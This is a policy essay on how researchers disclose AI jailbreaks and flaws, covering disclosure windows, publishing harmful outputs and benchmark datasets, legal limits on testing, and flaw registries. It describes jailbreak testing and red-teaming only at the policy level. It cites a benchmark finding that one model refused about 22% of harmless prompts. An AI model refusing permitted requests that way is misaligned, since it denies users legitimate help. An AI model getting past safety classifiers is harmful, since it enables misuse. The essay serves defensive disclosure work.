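They also suggest that companies may stay silent to avoid liability. If a company acknowledges a report and somebody later gets hurt, the victim's lawyers could use the acknowledgment as evidence of negligence. As a sign that companies worry about this, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability for mass harm, which OpenAI later stopped supporting. That shows concern about lawsuits, but not that any company ignores reports because of it. Ignoring reports would also be a poor defense, because an unanswered email is evidence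 too.

They ask developers for four changes now:

1. After a fix or a set period, confidentiality agreements should cover only prompts and harmful outputs.
2. Developers should publish the standard by which they grade jailbreaks, ideally with an appeal to an independent expert. If a company overrules the expert, its leaders should have to sign off, and the published statistics should count the decision.
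3. Reporting routes should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two to test one product.
4. Developers should regularly share jailbreak data and repairs with one another. The Frontier Model Forum has already arranged an agreement for this, and its members should say how much they use it.

None of these changes would require a company to fix anything. A longer-term proposal is for an independent body to handle reports and publish how long each developer takes to fix the jailbreaks reported to it. Those figures could be compared with the Zero Day Initiative's record for software, and would probably put more pressure on slow developers than any of the four changes.

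### Transluce's policy

An organization that tests models can also set its own disclosure terms without waiting for developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab in San Francisco, did this on 27 August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2026) divides flaws into two categories and promises advance notice for only one.

To count as a *security vulnerability*, a problem must be reproducible and widely considered undesirable, it must be one that could soon cause concrete harm by giving malicious people meaningful help, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Traditional security flaws generally qualify, as do a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those that help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

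*Behavioral flaws* are everything else that Transluce usually studies, including flattery, deception, hate speech and harm to users' mental health. The dangerous dieting advice would belong here.

When Transluce finds a security vulnerability, it generally tells the developer first. If the system is already public, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of that notice. The two can agree to wait longer if the developer shows a good-faith effort to repair the flaw. If Transluce reasonably believes that the flaw affects other systems, it may also tell those systems' developers and hosting platforms.

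Transluce decides case by case whether to give a developer notice of a behavioral flaw. It considers whether a feasible fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Keeping quiet about bad dieting advice for 60 days wouldn't stop any attacker, but it would leave people with eating disorders using the chatbot without a warning. Immediate publication therefore makes more sense for that kind of flaw than for a weapons jailbreak.

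The policy has five exceptions:

- Transluce may withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, such as details that help someone make a weapon, especially when nobody can patch the system. It may give the developer more detail than the public.
- It may hold back some of the working attacks even from the developer, so that it can use them later to check the repair. In the homework example, a tester who kept the other 19 versions would notice that most of them still worked.
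- It may skip advance notice for a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy offering safe harbor, or that has shown a pattern of retaliating against researchers.
- If it has signed a confidentiality agreement in return for special access, the agreement takes priority, though Transluce will try to follow the spirit of the policy.
- It may remove sensitive personal information.

The exception for uncooperative developers gives companies a reason to adopt a safe harbor and spares Transluce from identifying itself to a company that might punish it. But it could harm the company's users, who didn't choose its legal policy. Transluce can limit that harm by withholding the working prompt from the public under the first exception. It would be better still to keep warning the developer wherever notice could prevent serious harm, perhaps through a third party.

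Transluce's policy names universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but it also requires a vulnerability to have a feasible fix. A developer could argue, as Google has, that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. If Transluce accepted that argument, a universal jailbreak might no longer count as a security vulnerability. The policy would work better if it counted a filter that blocks most uses of a technique as a fix.

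Lent and colleagues recommend telling developers 60 to 90 days before publication. Sixty days should be long enough to put a filter in place, since OpenAI widened one in five days. It will often be too short for retraining, and even 90 days might be. A researcher who waits for the underlying weakness to disappear could wait indefinitely, so it seems reasonable to base the window on how long a filter takes and leave the working prompts out of the publication.

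### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce wrote its policy to meet AEF-1, "Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations", a standard for independent testing of AI systems. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent testing organizations, publishes it. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* invited people to a San Diego event where the network planned to release a new standard. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) credits AEF-1 to Conrad Stosz and colleagues and dates its updated first version to 4 December 2025.

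Most of the standard concerns what evaluators need to do their work properly. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes its conditions. Evaluators must at least be able to send the model any questions they like, and ideally to look inside it. They need enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must control the scope, the methods and how they present the results, and be open about how they reached them.

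In return, Requirement 5.4 obliges evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find during independent evaluations. As Transluce describes it, the requirement is to have a policy, so another evaluator could presumably choose a different disclosure window or different exceptions. A developer can at least learn the terms before testing starts, and outsiders can see whether the evaluator kept to them.

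The standard binds evaluators who adopt it but does not make developers fix flaws. Adan and colleagues add that it assumes the evaluator already has enough access to be assessed. A researcher who depends on a developer's free credits may have the right policy and still hesitate to set a firm publication date, because the developer could refuse to renew the credits.

### When many developers are affected

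Whisper Leak shows how hard it is to choose one publication date for 28 companies. Even if the researchers sent their notices on the last day of June, a 60-day window would have ended on 29 August, before Mistral and Microsoft fixed the problem. A 90-day window would have ended on 28 September, still before Microsoft's fix. By waiting until November, the researchers gave both companies time to protect their users. Waiting longer would not have helped users of the companies that had already declined to act.

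Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of the 28 had a 2% chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak would be about 43% (1 − 0.98^28). A researcher with a potent jailbreak could reduce this risk by first testing which models it works on and warning only their developers. But Longpre and Appel point out that companies build models into products without always saying so, which makes it hard to list everyone who needs to know.

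Notifying developers also takes time that researchers may not have. Lent and colleagues observe that a program can test a technique on dozens of models, but disclosure still depends on personal correspondence with each company. A shared body that passes on reports would reduce this work.

Benchmarks, which test many systems at once, need rules agreed in advance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) comes from an industry consortium that notifies companies of their results and lets them decline publication under certain conditions. The consortium treated every decision to publish as irreversible. It released an overall grade for each system but withheld the prompts, the specific attacks and the scores for each type of harm. The public results therefore lack the detail a company needs to fix a particular weakness, so any fix depends on what the company receives privately.

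### Open-weight models

Warning a developer can achieve much less once the model's weights are public, because nobody can recall the copies and some organizations stop maintaining a model after release. Lent and colleagues still advise researchers to make a reasonable attempt to warn the developer or the site that hosts the model, by opening an issue on the model's page or emailing the accompanying paper's authors. Nasr and colleagues did something similar in 2023, when they sent early drafts to the creators of five families of public models, including LLaMA and Mistral.

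A warning can still help the developer with its next model, and hosting platforms that run the current model for customers can put a filter in front of it. Researchers therefore have good reason to follow Transluce in notifying those platforms as well as developers. Breitenbach and Wood found that their attack also worked on open models, and concluded that organizations running such models themselves would have to build their own defenses.

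Those organizations can't defend against a jailbreak they haven't heard of, and a researcher has no list of who they are. Public disclosure may be the only way to reach them, but it also reaches people who downloaded the model to misuse it. A 60-day wait gives hosting companies time to add filters, but copies already downloaded stay vulnerable, so the wait doesn't make the method safer to release.

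## Handling harmful outputs and datasets in published research

A researcher who keeps a jailbreak's working prompt secret still has to convince readers that the jailbreak worked. The model's reply is the obvious evidence, but publishing a reply that contains usable weapons advice gives that advice to anyone who reads the paper.

A jailbreak study usually produces a list of forbidden requests, the full prompts that got them answered, and the replies. A request for a nerve agent recipe doesn't help a criminal make one, but the replies can be the most dangerous material. Readers still need the replies to judge the result. Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) point out in *FORTRESS* that some supposed jailbreaks yield only fictional locations or instructions that wouldn't lead to meaningful action.

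### What authors can show

Authors have several ways to limit the danger, and most make the work harder to check:

- A content warning costs nothing in reproducibility, because all the material is still there. It helps readers who would rather not see abuse, but it doesn't prevent misuse.
- Redaction removes the quantities, names or steps that would make a reply useful. Readers can see that the model cooperated but not whether the missing parts were correct.
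- A harmless stand-in task replaces the dangerous request. In the online game Gandalf, players try to make a chatbot reveal a secret password. Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, planned to use it to introduce workshop participants to prompt injection. Anyone can repeat such an experiment in full, but a trick that gets a password out of a chatbot may fail against a model trained to refuse weapons questions.
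- With access on request, the authors give the full material to people they approve, as FAR.AI does with its unredacted leaderboard report. Everyone else has to trust those people, and the arrangement lasts only as long as somebody answers the requests.
- A private test set lets its owners give every new model the same test. Outsiders can't repeat the test or see whether the questions were fair.
- Publishing scores without prompts or outputs costs the most. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, an industry report, warns that a higher count of harmful outputs may only mean that a company tested more or got better at detecting them.

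Withholding model replies does the most damage when the grading is uncertain. Knight and colleagues used a panel of three AI models as judges, which agreed with human graders about 89% of the time. A reader who sees only the scores can't identify the roughly 11% of cases where they disagreed. Rerunning the prompts may not help either, because the developer may have changed or retired the model. Knight and colleagues could store the replies securely and let an outside expert regrade a sample, which would catch bad grading without publishing anything dangerous.

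### From AdvBench to private test items

AdvBench is the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with their attack code in 2023. HarmBench, a benchmark released in 2024, drew partly on AdvBench and added copyright and multimodal risks, according to Knight and colleagues. Later benchmarks incorporated both, so the same requests have been public in several places for years.

Early tests often counted a jailbreak as successful if the reply lacked a phrase such as "sorry". This method was easy to reproduce but unreliable, since a model can apologize and then comply.

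FORTRESS, from the AI data company Scale AI, covers weapons, political violence and terrorism, and crime. Experienced red-teamers wrote its 500 adversarial prompts, each with a jailbreak technique built in, so the release reveals more than a list of bare requests would. Each prompt comes with a harmless counterpart and four to seven yes-or-no questions for grading the reply. The grading questions are a good substitute for published outputs because they show readers what counts as harmful without giving an example. Readers can also rerun the test, but this produces new harmful replies and may break a developer's usage policy.

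The harmless counterparts show whether a model scores well simply by refusing too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average risk score of the 26 models tested, 14 out of 100, but refused about 22% of the harmless prompts. DeepSeek-R1 refused under 1% of them and had the highest risk score, 78.

Knight and colleagues acknowledged that the public set could help people misuse models, but thought it "essential to disclose this research in its entirety". They sent the findings and datasets to the developers before release. They are keeping a second set of prompts private for now to keep it out of training data. The prompts cover only unclassified information and leave out hacking, partly because it is hard to assess with automated judges.

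Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes much less of the test. By early December 2026 it had reports on 78 models and 17 benchmarks. The benchmarks all use private items, so readers can compare the results but can't examine the prompts behind them. On the chemical weapons benchmark, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance of getting past those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

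| Dataset | Public | Held back | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (2023) | Harmful requests, with attack code | No private test set | Full disclosure of the research |
| HarmBench (2024) | Harmful requests and testing code | No private test set | Comparing attacks and safeguards on the same requests |
| FORTRESS (2025) | 500 adversarial prompts, 500 harmless ones and the grading questions | A second set of prompts | Publication helps defenders, but the private set must stay out of training data |
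| Gray Swan's benchmarks (2026) | Scores for each model | The test items | Keeping the items out of training data |

In both recent cases, the owners kept prompts secret to keep the test accurate. Danger would be an equally good reason to withhold some prompts. Owners can safely publish a set withheld only to prevent contamination once they stop using it, but they may have to keep a dangerous set private.

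### How public prompts spoil later scores

Developers train models on huge amounts of web text, which can include published test prompts and articles explaining why those prompts are harmful. A developer can also train a model directly to refuse the prompts. Either way, the model may learn to recognize the test without becoming much safer.

A model might give harmful answers to 200 of 500 public prompts (40%). If its successor is trained on those prompts, it might fail on only 50 of them (10%) but still fail on 190 of 500 new prompts that use the same kinds of tricks (38%). The safeguards would have hardly improved, but anyone relying on the public test would think they were four times better. Publishing the harmful replies could distort the test in the other direction, because a later model might learn to give them.

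Private prompts can also leak, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the developer's servers, where they may be logged. The EU bans training on evaluators' tests, but only for tests under its Code of Practice. A developer that receives the whole dataset as a warning can also train on it, which is another reason to hold back some of the prompts, as Transluce's policy allows.

Gray Swan also gets new attacks from its public competitions. In one contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times. New attacks make it easier to replace old items, although contestants know the attacks they wrote.

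### Sexual material involving children

None of these ways of publishing solves the problem with sexual images of children, because in the United States a tester can commit a crime before publishing anything. Federal law forbids producing or possessing such images, including computer-generated ones that are indistinguishable from photographs of a real child, and it has no general exception for research. If a tester asks an image generator for one and the safeguards fail, she may have produced it. Keeping it as evidence may count as possession, and emailing it to the developer may count as distribution. Constitutional protection for images of wholly invented children is less settled, but few researchers would want to risk prosecution to test it.

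Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn as saying that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs". Arkansas and some other states exempt adversarial testing from their own laws, but those exemptions don't protect testers from federal charges.

Testers can look for warning signs without trying to produce an illegal image. A developer can switch off the image generator and measure how many forbidden requests its safety classifier blocks. Only the developer and its partners can run this test, because an outsider with an ordinary account can't switch off the generator. Testers can also check whether a model that is supposed to refuse all sexual imagery will produce sexual images of adults. Developers can search the training data for known abuse images, though Tech Policy Press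 notes that cleaning the data might not be enough. If the classifier blocks 99% of requests, these tests don't show what the model would have made from the other 1%.

In November 2025 the British government announced a change in the law that would let "authorised testers", including technology companies and child safety charities, check models before release, the BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025), Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, explained that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced serious legal risk, so they couldn't tell when their safeguards failed. He wrote that the bill already included a power to authorize tests for child abuse images. The amendment extended it to extreme pornography, advice on grooming, and intimate images made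 or shared without consent.

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on 29 April, and its testing power took effect on 29 June. The power lets the Secretary of State make regulations that create defenses for people the Secretary of State has authorized. The regulations can also set conditions, fees, and fines for breaking the conditions. Nobody can rely on the new defense until the government makes these regulations, and it is unclear whether it has.

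The Act does not limit authorization to companies and charities, so an independent researcher could in principle apply, though she would probably need secure storage and an organization's support. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) describes a planned group that would work to prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and support testers' wellbeing.

Researchers can also face legal risk over the models themselves. A government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new offense, punishable by up to five years in prison, of possessing or supplying a model optimized to make child abuse images. The testing power can cover that offense too, so an authorized tester could eventually examine such a model. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) warns that researchers who publish a general model may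 face legal risk over abuse images its users create.

The United States seems to have no federal equivalent of the British power. Pfefferkorn argued in a *New York Times* essay, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, that current law doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. She called for immediate hearings and a federal safe harbor for responsible testing, according to Newser. A 2025 Senate bill would protect developers from civil liability if they follow a federal framework for finding and removing abuse images in training data, according to congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*. It wouldn't protect someone from prosecution for testing a finished model.

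### Personal data in outputs

A researcher who proves a leak by publishing real contact details, such as those Nasr and his colleagues extracted from ChatGPT, repeats the harm to the people whose details leaked. She can usually report how many phone numbers appeared and how she checked that they were real, without printing any.

Replacing a number with a hash, a scrambled code computed from it, isn't safe. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit numbers, and a computer that tries ten million a second would get through them all in about 17 minutes.

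Under the proposed safe harbors, a researcher would also have to delete every copy of such data. Deletion protects the person whose data leaked but leaves nothing for a later reviewer to examine. The developer could solve this by confirming the leak in writing before the researcher deletes the data.

### The strain on testers

Somebody has to read harmful replies before anyone can redact or grade them. Gillespie and colleagues compare this work with content moderation, where repeated exposure to disturbing posts has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. Red-teamers also have to devise harmful scenarios, and may pretend to be a harasser, a trafficker, or a user with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. Acting against one's own values can cause distress known as "moral injury". There is little research on red-teamers specifically, so nobody knows how common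 moral injury is among them.

Teams can warn testers about the material, let them decline topics and encourage breaks. Offering counseling is also useful, but low use doesn't prove that testers are fine, since stigma or fear for their jobs can keep them away. Gillespie and colleagues criticize organizers who call an event safe because no one used the on-call therapists.

They think support from others who do the same work may be one of the most effective forms of help. Confidentiality agreements can hinder this support, and Zhang and colleagues add that they also make red-teaming hard to study. A bounty program could let testers discuss their working conditions and distress while requiring them to keep the jailbreak secret. Independent researchers are freer to talk about the work and to stop doing it, but they have no employer to pay for counseling.

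AI judges reduce how much people have to read. FORTRESS tested 26 models on 500 adversarial prompts, which makes 13,000 replies. Reading them at two minutes each would take one person more than 430 hours. People still wrote and reviewed the prompts, and graded replies to check the judges.

### What ethics boards review

University ethics boards mainly protect the people whom researchers study. Under the Common Rule, the US federal regulations on research with human subjects, a project generally needs review if researchers collect data about living people by interacting with them, or use identifiable private information. Typing jailbreaks into a chatbot usually involves neither. A board should review a study that recruits 50 people to read harmful replies and measures their distress, but it may not have to review one that pays them only to grade the same replies. If a chatbot reveals private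 records, the project might also need review, but often only after the researcher has seen them.

Under the Common Rule, boards are also not supposed to treat the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings as research risks. A board can therefore approve the consent forms without asking whether the dataset would help someone build a weapon. Conference reviewers may ask about this, but by then the researchers have usually collected the material. A university could have a security specialist read the storage and release plan before testing starts, but hobbyists would have to find such a reviewer themselves.

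## Who should record AI flaws and pass them on

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak, not yet misused, that makes chatbots from ten developers help with hacking. If she reports it to one developer, the other nine learn of it only if that developer passes the report on. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems and found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. Researchers who had found flaws affecting several developers had asked the team where to report them, and the answer was often several places, each with its own form.

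People have proposed extending the CVE system to AI, building separate registries, letting companies share reports among themselves, and reporting to the government.

### Where the jailbreak would fit today

Four organizations already collect reports of problems with any company's AI systems. The table uses a comparison of their forms by Longpre and colleagues, who checked most of the forms in mid-2025.

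| System | Who runs it | What it mainly covers | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Passes reports on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit | Harms that have happened | 7 | Yes | No |
| AVID (AI Vulnerability Database) | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance | Flaws in AI systems | 6 | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | Attack techniques | 15 | No | Yes |
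| CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) | Carnegie Mellon University | Coordination between vendors | 13 | Yes | Yes |

The AI Incident Database collects incidents reported in the news. By 2024 its incident numbers had reached at least 680. Incidents 541 and 623 involve lawyers who filed briefs citing cases that a chatbot had invented. The researcher's jailbreak would fit best after someone had misused it and a journalist had written about it, which is too late for a warning.

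AVID doesn't require a flaw to have caused harm, so the jailbreak would fit there. But AVID is a public catalog with no process for alerting the affected companies, and if an entry were published before a fix, attackers could see it as soon as developers did.

ATLAS helps defenders learn what kinds of attack exist. Its 53-field reporting form covers incidents, so it is better suited to attacks that somebody has carried out than to those a researcher has only tested.

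CERT/CC comes closest to what a jailbreak researcher needs, because its job is to help the finder of a flaw deal with several vendors at once. It handles security vulnerabilities, and its staff might not accept a jailbreak as one, but a 2019 case suggests they could. That year the security company Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, note that CERT/CC published a notice about the flaw even though the flaw never received a CVE number. A jailbreak that gets a harmful request past a safety classifier is a similar failure.

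Few AI researchers would think of going to CERT/CC, though. Longpre and colleagues found that these researchers knew even less about CERT/CC and MITRE than about developers' own reporting routes.

### One number for one flaw

A CVE number gives a flaw a shared name. Without one, ten developers would file the same jailbreak under ten internal ticket numbers, and their security teams couldn't easily tell they were all working on the same technique.

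The CVE program's current rules probably exclude most jailbreaks. The program could change them, but it would still have trouble identifying the affected products. CVE entries use standard product names so that a company can look up whether it runs an affected version, but a hosted chatbot can change without a visible version number. Cattell and colleagues add that once the developer has fixed a problem, outsiders can no longer reproduce it.

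A registry also has to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. If a pupil finds 20 rewordings of a prompt that get answers out of the homework helper, the registry could list them as one entry or 20. Security researchers told Longpre and colleagues that reports with small differences in wording could flood a reporting system. They suggested software that compares the meaning of reports instead of looking for exact matches. This would catch a reworded prompt, but it might miss prompts that exploit the same weakness and look unrelated.

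The lack of agreed categories for AI flaws is a smaller obstacle to recording them than it seems. The AI Incident Database and the OECD classify harms differently, which makes their records hard to combine. But the CVE list of software vulnerabilities began in 1999 without standard product names, weakness categories or severity scores. According to Cattell and colleagues, those were formally established only in the mid-2000s.

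A separate AI registry would avoid the argument over whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability, and would not add work to the already strained CVE program. But security teams, which already check CVE entries, would have to learn to check another list.

### Coordinated Flaw Disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose a separate scheme called Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, with its own identifiers modeled on CVE numbers. They define a flaw as unexpected behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". A developer therefore has to state what its system is for and which weaknesses it doesn't plan to fix. It does this in an expanded model card, a document that describes a model's purpose and limits. A report then goes through these steps:

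1. The researcher submits the inputs, the outputs that the model should not have produced, and an argument that they contradict the model card.
2. The developer checks whether the examples support the claim and whether the behavior really contradicts the card. It can reject the report as out of scope, or because the examples are a biased sample.
3. If the researcher disagrees, she can appeal to an independent panel. The panel may examine confidential data that the developer won't show her.
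4. Once the developer or the panel accepts the flaw, the system saves the examples and reruns them on later versions, because a flaw that disappears from one version can return in the next.

The panel would give researchers the outside judge that most developers' programs lack. The proposal's weak point is that the developer writes the model card. One of its sample scope statements describes a language model with no protections and excludes prompt injection. A developer could use similar wording to exclude every jailbreak report.

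The proposal partly deals with this through a "common use" clause, which brings a purpose into scope when enough people use a model for it, even if the developer never planned for that use. The clause would help a researcher studying dangerous dieting advice, since many people may ask chatbots about diets. It would help much less with jailbreak research, because few customers use a chatbot to plan attacks.

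The scheme could also create a confusing record for the jailbreak that affects ten developers' models. Each developer would have its own model card, so the same technique might count as a flaw in seven of the models and as expected behavior in the other three.

### The test at DEF CON in 2024

Organizers tested the scheme at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 on OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a model that screens for harmful requests and replies. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the event. The organizers gave OLMo a model card with deliberately unachievable claims and offered $10,000 for evidence that it fell short of them. Over two days, 495 participants produced 200 reports and earned $7,400.

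Judges asked whether a flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. They sent most reports back at the first stage. Many participants had submitted a single prompt that produced a harmful answer, which didn't show that the model failed systematically.

To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and reserved $500 for proof of a wider failure. Participants found they could mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, and by the end of the first day the judges had stopped paying for them. Both the early rejections and this change frustrated one security engineer. After several talks with the judges, he learned to demonstrate systematic failures, and he left with $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid.

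His progress is encouraging, but it took a lot of help. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed without staff there to work through problems with participants in person. That kind of support would be hard to provide in an online program that receives reports from strangers all year.

The software recorded every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't report only the attempts that worked. A researcher who tests ten commercial chatbots from her own accounts has no such neutral record, so developers have to trust her count or repeat the test.

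Another participant, a policy researcher, showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The judges accepted the report and changed the model card to rule out using the model for legal advice. The change warns a careful company considering a legal product built on OLMo, but it doesn't help someone who asks the model a legal question, because the model still gives the same bad answer.

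The judges also found a mistake in their own setup. When WildGuard flagged a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, instead of refusing outright, and this made jailbreaks easier. A registry entry that named only OLMo would have attributed the flaw to the wrong component, so entries about chatbots need to describe as much of the system as the researcher can.

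The event was a poor test of the independent panel. The judges came from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, UL Research Institutes. Volunteers argued the participants' side, but McGregor and colleagues describe no separate body that could overrule the judges.

### A standard report and a center to send it to

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed a standard AI Flaw Report that any developer could use. Longpre and Appel summarize its fields. For the hacking jailbreak, the researcher might fill them in like this:

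- System: the ten models, with versions where she can find them, and whether she used the website or an API.
- Timestamps: when she ran the tests. The form can add some details automatically.
- Description: what the technique does, in a few sentences.
- Reproduction: the prompts and settings that a developer needs to repeat the result.
- Policies violated: each developer's rule against helping with cyberattacks.
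- Tags: labels that help the recipient set priorities, such as "cybersecurity".
- Frequency: 62 successes in 100 attempts on one model and three in 100 on another.

The last field matters most for jailbreaks because many work only some of the time. A hundred attempts are enough to show that the first model is much easier to jailbreak than the second, but not enough to distinguish a 3% success rate from a 6% one.

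The paper also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive these reports and send them to everyone who could help fix the flaws, including developers and the companies that supply their data. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) explains how tags could determine who receives each report. For example, Meta might subscribe to the tag "Llama 3.3", while a government agency might subscribe to reports of any flaw that affects cybersecurity.

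Tags can only route a report to the developers of models the researcher has named. If she tested four models and the technique works on ten, the developers of the other six may not hear about it. A center with its own access to the major models could test the technique on all of them, which would help more than a mailing list. The center would need the developers' permission, since most of them forbid jailbreaking.

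No such center seems to exist yet, but FLARE-AI does part of the job. Eighteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits presented it in June 2026 after consulting 49 experts. Reporters use an online form, where they first answer whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form stops and directs them to the proper authorities. Otherwise they fill in six required fields, or as many as 30 if they have the details. They can download the finished report or have FLARE-AI send it to developers, CERT/CC and public databases.

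This saves a lot of typing, since the required fields on the forms for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI's security bounty and CERT/CC add up to at least 30. But FLARE-AI doesn't change what the recipients accept. Google's program excludes jailbreaks however they are reported. FLARE-AI also has no staff to argue with a company, agree on a publication date or chase a reply. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or faster fixes.

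### Sharing among companies

Members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share jailbreak data and fixes, and this could be the fastest way to report a jailbreak to several developers. The researcher would tell one member, whose safety team would warn the others, and no outsider would need to see the prompts. This could also help a tester whose confidentiality agreement stops her from contacting rival developers.

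How much the members share is unclear. Longpre and colleagues found that developers rarely seem to pass reports to competitors, but this is weak evidence because confidential sharing would leave few public traces. If the secrecy means the researcher can't tell whether her report has reached the other nine developers, she has to contact them all herself, and the agreement saves her no work. A member could solve this by telling her which companies it had warned.

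Any of the ten developers outside the Forum would still need a separate warning. So would the many smaller companies that build products on members' models, unless their suppliers told them.

### The federal clearinghouse

The US government now has its own channel, but it handles software bugs. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House told several agencies, including the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scans for software vulnerabilities, confirm those found, and coordinate patches.

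The Trump administration launched Gold Eagle, an AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities, in July. The Treasury houses it, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

The order names AI companies and critical infrastructure operators as voluntary partners, and The Record adds that open-source software providers take part. Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* quotes the White House as saying reports already come "from across industries and sectors". The results go to "defenders across the federal government and the private sector". The order gives independent researchers no role, though they might be able to submit a finding through a participating company.

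The order also doesn't mention jailbreaks. If the researcher's jailbroken chatbot found a bug in a hospital's software, Gold Eagle could help get the bug fixed, but the jailbreak would fall outside the clearinghouse's stated job.

The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and other laws against people who use AI to break into computers. Testing a system with its owner's permission is still legal, but a researcher who isn't sure she had permission may not want to send federal agencies a detailed account of what she did.

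Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but can't order companies to make them. At the launch, the administration had not explained how it would protect sensitive data or how the clearinghouse would work with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, but that Gold Eagle could help organizations decide what to patch first.

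The administration could extend Gold Eagle to jailbreaks, which would give all ten developers a common contact. Some researchers would still object to the NSA's involvement. The agency both defends American computer systems and spies on foreign ones, so it could have a reason to keep a useful technique secret.

### What a shared record should contain

A collection of working jailbreaks would be worth stealing. Suppose each of ten developers has 30 unfixed jailbreaks on file, all different, and a central registry holds all 300. A thief who broke into the registry would get attacks on all ten companies, rather than the 30 attacks on one company that a single developer's files would yield. Developers would still need their own copies to make repairs, so the registry would add a target without removing any.

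Longpre and colleagues warn about this risk, and FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally. A permanent registry could reduce the risk by leaving out the prompts. It could record each flaw's number, the affected models, the kind of harm, the dates and the success rate. These details are enough for developers to know that they are discussing the same flaw.

Such entries soon go out of date. A jailbreak that worked 62 times out of 100 in March may work less often by June if the developer has added a filter or replaced the model. Cattell and colleagues propose keeping the examples and rerunning them regularly, which requires somebody to store the prompts. Leaving the prompts out of a registry protects them from theft but makes its entries harder to update.

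The best compromise is probably for developers to rerun the prompts, which they already have, and add dated results to the public entry. CERT/CC or a government tester could check a sample of these results. The checker should also try variations the developer hasn't seen.

Members-only sharing avoids some of these risks but leaves customers unable to tell which companies fix their flaws. Companies may share more freely when the press and their customers can't see the reports, which is a fair reason for secrecy while a jailbreak still works, but not once the disclosure window has closed. A registry could then publish the entry without the prompts, listing when each developer received the report and when it blocked the technique. If nine of the ten developers had blocked it within a week, customers could see which one had not.
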